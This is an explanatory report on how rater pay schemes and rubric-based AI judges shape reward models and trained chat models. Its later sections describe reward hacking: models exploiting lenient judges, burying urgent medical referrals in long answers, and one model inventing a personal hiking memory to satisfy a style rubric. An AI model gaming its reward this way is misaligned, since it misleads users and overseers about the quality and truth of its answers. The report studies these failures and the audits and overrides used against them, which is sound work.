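If raters were paid simply for agreeing, they would earn more by always choosing the first answer than by reading carefully. Peer prediction pays nothing for always choosing the first answer. But choosing the longer answer depends on the answers themselves, so the subtraction doesn't remove the reward for it, and raters who all do this earn more, with less effort, than raters who all read carefully. If the longer answer is better 60% of the time, a rater who chooses by length among careful colleagues earns only 0.06, so careful reading can persist if the extra pay for it makes up for the effort. But a careful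 rater among colleagues who choose by length also earns only 0.06, so peer prediction can preserve either habit.

This version doesn't help the rater who has found the mistake in the longer answer either. She still expects most colleagues to choose that answer, so voting with them still pays more. Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* handles this case by asking each rater for her own choice and a prediction of how the others will choose. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted. If raters predict that 15% will choose the short answer and 25% do, that choice scores log(25/15), or about 0.51, and the longer answer scores log(75/85), or about −0.13. The method relies on raters who found the mistake predicting a larger share for the short answer than other raters do. It also takes more of each rater's time and needs many raters for each comparison, whereas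 preference data often has only one or two.

A simpler way to protect raters who disagree is to judge their reasons. Under METR's peer-judged bonus, a code reviewer could disagree with everyone and still earn extra pay by pointing to a real bug. This approach requires raters to write explanations and colleagues to have time to read them, and those colleagues might still prefer reviews that agree with their own.

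### From careless ratings to a trained model

None of these experiments trained a model on the work done under the different pay schemes. The link between raters' pay and a model's behaviour is therefore inferred from two separate findings, that pay changes the quality of people's work and that the quality of ratings changes the model.

For the second finding, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler, in which the performance of models trained for summarising and dialogue was highly sensitive to noise (wrong or random labels) in the preference data. Liu and colleagues also cite estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many datasets are noisy. These estimates don't show how much of the noise comes from haste, since raters with different tastes also give contradictory labels.

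The kind of carelessness probably matters as much as the amount. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with a mistake. The usual formula for reward models then scores the short answer higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If half the raters flip a coin instead, the short answer still gets 70% of the votes, and its lead falls to 0.85. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, and the developer could partly make up for the smaller lead by collecting more ratings or optimising harder.

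If that half of the raters always choose the longer answer, the shorter one gets only 45% of the votes, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.2 lower than the longer one. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only make the reward model estimate the wrong preference more precisely, and optimising harder would make the chat model more likely to produce answers with the mistake. The quality checks are least effective against this kind of carelessness, because raters who share a shortcut give consistent ratings and agree with one another.

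Time limits could push raters to judge answers by length and tone, which are quicker to assess than accuracy. Hurried raters are also poorly placed to catch the errors of a model that has learned to sound convincing. Yet raters may rely on length and tone even when they have plenty of time. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors in confident answers, and carelessness didn't seem to be the main reason, so paying raters to take more care might improve the ratings less than an employer hopes.

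A developer could test how the time allowed for rating affects a chat model's factual accuracy by randomly assigning raters 10 or 30 minutes for the same comparisons, training a reward model and a chat model on each group's choices, and scoring both chat models against an answer key. The same design would work for a golden-question bonus or for agreement pay. A developer can't isolate these effects by looking at an existing model, because its training data mixes the work of many raters, often with AI-generated data as well.

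## Rubrics and AI judges in place of overall judgement

Raters in a hurry may judge a long medical answer by its length and tone. A developer can instead ask an expert to write one list of what a good answer to a question should contain, and have an AI judge check every answer to that question against it. This makes detailed checking practical for a whole training run, but the judge checks only what is on the list.

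### How a rubric becomes a reward

One example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (the usual unit for such doses), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven items based on this answer. Applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq are essential, explaining the partial dose is important, and interpreting one of the laboratory values is optional. A "pitfall" item covers answers that don't mention the risk of overcorrection.

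An AI judge decides whether an answer satisfies each rubric item. The reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. A language model wrote their rubrics from reference answers, so any expert judgement affected the reward only indirectly.

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A baby that young with a fever needs to see a doctor urgently. The table shows a rubric with four criteria and the verdicts on two answers.

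| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs, such as poor feeding | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Advises light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.0/2.7 = 0.37 | 1.7/2.7 = 0.63 |

The long answer scores much higher, even though it might lead the parent to keep the baby at home. If training compares these two attempts, their average score is 0.5 and the adjustment favours the long one. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that a sum can give the same reward to answers that satisfy different criteria. Here, the advice to get urgent care earns as much as the advice on thermometers and clothing combined.

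Better weights would help. If urgent care had a weight of 2, the short answer would win by 0.54 to 0.46. But somebody has to choose such weights for every question, and in a long rubric the many minor items can together outweigh the vital one.

### Physicians' criteria and AI judges

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, with nearly ten on average and about 48,000 in total. They cover accuracy, safety and communication, and an AI model applies them. A separate group of criteria, agreed on by physicians, is used to check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by clearly referring them to emergency care.

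Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with those of human experts in medicine and science. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied criteria and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range that HealthBench and a similar benchmark reported for agreement between human graders. So on a single criterion, each of these models seems to agree with an expert about as well as another expert would.

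Cheaper judges are less reliable. On answers from an untrained model, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the majority of the three larger models on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones. Most of its mistakes gave the answers too much credit.

Agreement on each criterion also doesn't show that the total score is right. A physician and an AI judge could agree on all eight verdicts in the table above, and the long answer would still score higher.

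### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions, and again on about 20,000 scientific ones, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave the whole answer a single score from 1 to 10. This improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with a judge that scored answers without a rubric. The fixed weighted sum did somewhat less well. Using the same rubric for every question was worse than using one written for each question.

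A smaller experiment used 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations for training and a separate 1,000 for testing. In every row of the table, the judge gave one overall score.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The question only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
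| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric made from a reference answer added 12. The AI-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, as long as the model writing them had a reference answer.

However, HealthBench favors this method because it also scores answers by counting the criteria they meet. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader in the main comparison, so some of the gain may come from learning that judge's scoring quirks. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem, and the gain there was smaller.

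In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics on ordinary user requests. They collected answers of varying quality to 130,000 requests and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model list the ways such answers could fail. The same model then scored new answers on each item, helped by a small program where an exact check was possible. The researchers used the totals to pick the better answer in each pair and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those choices. The table compares this method with picking the better answer by an overall score from the same 72-billion-parameter judge, or by Skywork, a leading reward model.

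| Test | Before training | Judge's overall score | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The second and last columns used the same judge, so the difference between their results comes from the checklist. The checklist helped most on detailed instructions, which are easy to turn into a list. The paper's title is too strong, though, since Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard.

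Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used more than 10,000 rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in writing, empathy and following instructions. They report a "seesaw effect". Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the model's scores on two tests of instruction following, Collie and IFEval, by 6.0 and 5.9 points. Training only on instructions lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. METR's studies of coding agents lacked this kind of comparison. Each kind of training made the model worse at the task it didn't score, but either a change of style or a shortage of capacity could be the cause.

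The researchers then trained the model in two stages, first on instructions and then on creativity. Its average over seven tests rose by 5.2 points, though its IFEval score fell by 1.9. They say the model kept its reasoning ability. Its average on five reasoning tests hardly changed, but it gained 4.2 points on one mathematics test and lost 4.3 on coding and 2.7 on science questions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports an outside test in which the released model again got better at general requests and worse at following instructions.

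A sample answer from Huang and colleagues shows how a rubric can omit something basic. When asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it had no personal experiences, while the trained model described a three-day solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The style rubric rewarded an authentic voice and sensory detail but had no item for whether the story was true. They present the trained model's answer as a success, which it would be if the user wanted fiction.

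### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific rubrics and had three larger models regrade its answers. They measured how often all three rejected credit that the training judge had newly given since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges' typical mistakes included accepting half of a two-part requirement, treating an implied point as stated, and giving credit for mentioning the right topic.

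A stronger judge therefore removes much of the problem. But when the researchers asked the same three models to compare the medical answers from before and after training with this stronger judge, they chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions if they used the rubric and the original model on 78.4% if they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

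Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' content explains this reversal. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted material. An expert can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. HealthBench has a similar but milder imbalance, with 76% of the weight on including things. The trained model's HealthBench score rose throughout this run, so it didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers warn that their evidence is correlational and that they ran each training setup only once.

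*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment that changed how the criteria were combined but not their wording. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not part of the reward, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of that case's consensus criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

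The researchers' explanation is close to the economists' model. A weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to satisfy. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while adding a reminder to drink water takes almost no effort. The researchers checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point.

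After training, the model's answers were four times as long, but shortening them by 42% didn't improve the consensus score, so length wasn't the main cause of the loss. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer got credit only if it satisfied every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss.

The clearest match with multitask distortion comes from Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They divided rubrics into separate dimensions of quality and found that some dimensions got systematically worse as the total score rose. Training favoured the dimensions with the most criteria. In the coding example, training on a rubric with six items on correctness and one on documentation would favour correctness, even though the rubric scores both.

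A rubric can also give honest answers lower scores, much as an answer key does. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests AI-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one case, an answer that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than an honest answer.

Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's creative writing almost every time and its dialogue more often than not. In *Autorubric* (2026), training a small Qwen model on expert-curated criteria raised its rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. That improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used the 81 test requests to choose the best version of the model.

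Most of the evidence of harm also comes from AI judges, whose overall judgements can be erratic. In the scientific part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the trained model in about 99% of comparisons and another preferred the untrained model in 90%. The medical result is more convincing because the judges agreed and physicians wrote the consensus criteria, although an AI model applied them.

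### Fixed rules and expert prediction

Psychologists have compared fixed rules with expert judgement since the 1950s, and the rules have usually done at least as well. In a typical study, an expert reads a patient's file and predicts what will happen, while a formula makes the same prediction from a few facts in the file. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl on a review of 136 such studies by Grove and colleagues (2000). Meehl reports that the expert did better than the formula in no more than 5% of them.

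Like other fixed metrics, a formula is more consistent than an expert's overall judgement. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. With a rubric, people or AI models only judge whether each item is present, which they do well, and a formula adds up the results.

Later medical evidence is less favourable to rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Rules and doctors generally made different trade-offs between missing cases and clearing patients, and no rule did better than doctors on both. The review had few studies to draw on, and they tested the rules alone, not as an aid to a doctor.

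Even the stronger record in Grove's review applies only partly to rubrics, because researchers usually fit a statistical formula to known outcomes, such as which patients relapsed, whereas a rubric's weights are somebody's opinion. The exact weights may not matter much, since Gunjal and colleagues got a slightly higher HealthBench score when they removed the importance labels.

The more serious difference is that nobody in those studies was trying to raise the formula's score, and a patient's illness doesn't depend on it. Training, however, changes a model's answers to raise their reward. Suppose a rubric correctly gives 0.5 to 98% of a model's answers but gives 1.0 to the other 2%, which are a rare kind of bad answer. On a random sample of these answers, the rubric is right 98% of the time. If training follows the ideal RLHF formula with a penalty strength of 0.1, each bad answer becomes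 e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the others. Bad answers then make up 75% of the total, and the same rubric is right only 25% of the time.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from theory, that over-optimisation depends mainly on whether the reward can distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. An untrained model produces few of either, so a grader's average accuracy on ordinary answers is not very informative about over-optimisation.

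High agreement between AI judges and physicians on ordinary answers doesn't establish that the agreement will survive training. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini agreed with stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria before training, but by the end of training the stronger judges unanimously rejected most of the new credit it gave. Viswanathan and colleagues found that Skywork matched people's choices much better than the team's checklists did on a standard test of reward models, with 90% against 81% on difficult conversations, yet the checklists produced the better model on detailed instructions.

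### Overrides, changing criteria and audits

An override lets one serious failure cancel the credit for everything else. The table shows two kinds of override applied to the example of the baby with a fever. It also adds a third answer, which meets all four criteria but mentions urgent care only in its last line.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Veto if urgent care is missing | Veto if urgent care is missing or buried |
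|---|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Long, without urgent care | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, urgent care in the last line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

After Huang and colleagues noticed their model earning high scores with tricks, they added a veto that gave zero to any answer that opened by praising the user's question or that praised itself. They report that the veto made longer training possible, but they don't give separate figures for its effect.

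*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a better test. The researchers grouped the criteria into two to five parts of the medical task and gave each part a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for that part. The score on the consensus criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, and the HealthBench score from 32.1 to 35.0. The untrained model still scored far higher on the consensus criteria, at 54.1. A failure clause cancels credit only within its own part, so a model can still make up for failing one part by doing well on another. The clauses also cover only failures specified in advance.

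An overall judgement can catch failures that nobody listed. In the same study, having the judge score the original list as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss, slightly more than grouping the criteria did. Xia and colleagues add a signal based on overall preferences to cover dimensions the rubric omits. They report generally better answers than with either signal alone or a simple combination of the two. After early models wrote overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, Viswanathan and colleagues added a broad item to every checklist, asking whether the answer addresses the request directly and suits the context. But overall judgements also have weaknesses, including a bias towards confident answers.

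Hiding the criteria does little by itself, because the model usually doesn't see the rubric during training and learns from the scores what the rubric rewards. Hidden criteria are more useful when they are kept out of the reward. The physicians' consensus criteria were kept out in that experiment, and they revealed the damage, though they didn't prevent it.

A developer can also keep changing the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests this by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. The method may stop a model from relying on a judge's mistakes about particular items, but it shouldn't do much about bad priorities. In the example of the baby, the long answer that leaves out urgent care scores at least as high as the short one whichever single criterion is dropped, and its average reward is 0.65 against 0.35. The researchers measure success by the gap between the training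 judge and a stronger judge applying the same criteria, which can't show whether the rubric omits something. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises the rubric during training, with some criteria fixed and others open to change. This could add a missing item if the system detects the problem.

Experts could also audit a random sample of answers. None of the training experiments above made such audits part of the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest by regularly having AI models, instead of experts, regrade answers to 300 test questions. The regrading showed when training with the weaker judge had stopped helping, which the training judge's own scores never did.

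Huang and colleagues looked for tricks among answers with unusually high scores, which is a more efficient way to find exploits than a random audit. Suppose 2% of answers exploit the rubric, and all of them are in the top-scoring tenth. An expert who reads 50 random answers has a 64% chance of seeing at least one exploit, while an expert who reads 50 from the top tenth is almost certain to see several. But only the random sample would include good answers that the rubric scores too low, such as the short one about the baby.

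Developers can use audits to improve the rubric or include the results directly in the reward. In *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric that people had revised was generally stricter than AI-written ones, which suggests that experts often find criteria that are too easy to satisfy. Including rare audits in the reward is harder. An employer can deter cheating with occasional checks if the penalty is large enough, but training methods that rescale scores within each group of attempts limit the effect of any penalty. In a group of eight, a single penalized answer affects the model about 2.6 times as strongly as an undetected exploit does in a group where half the attempts use it, whether the penalty is 5 points or 500. If experts can check only one answer in a hundred, the combined effect of the undetected exploits will easily exceed that of the penalties.
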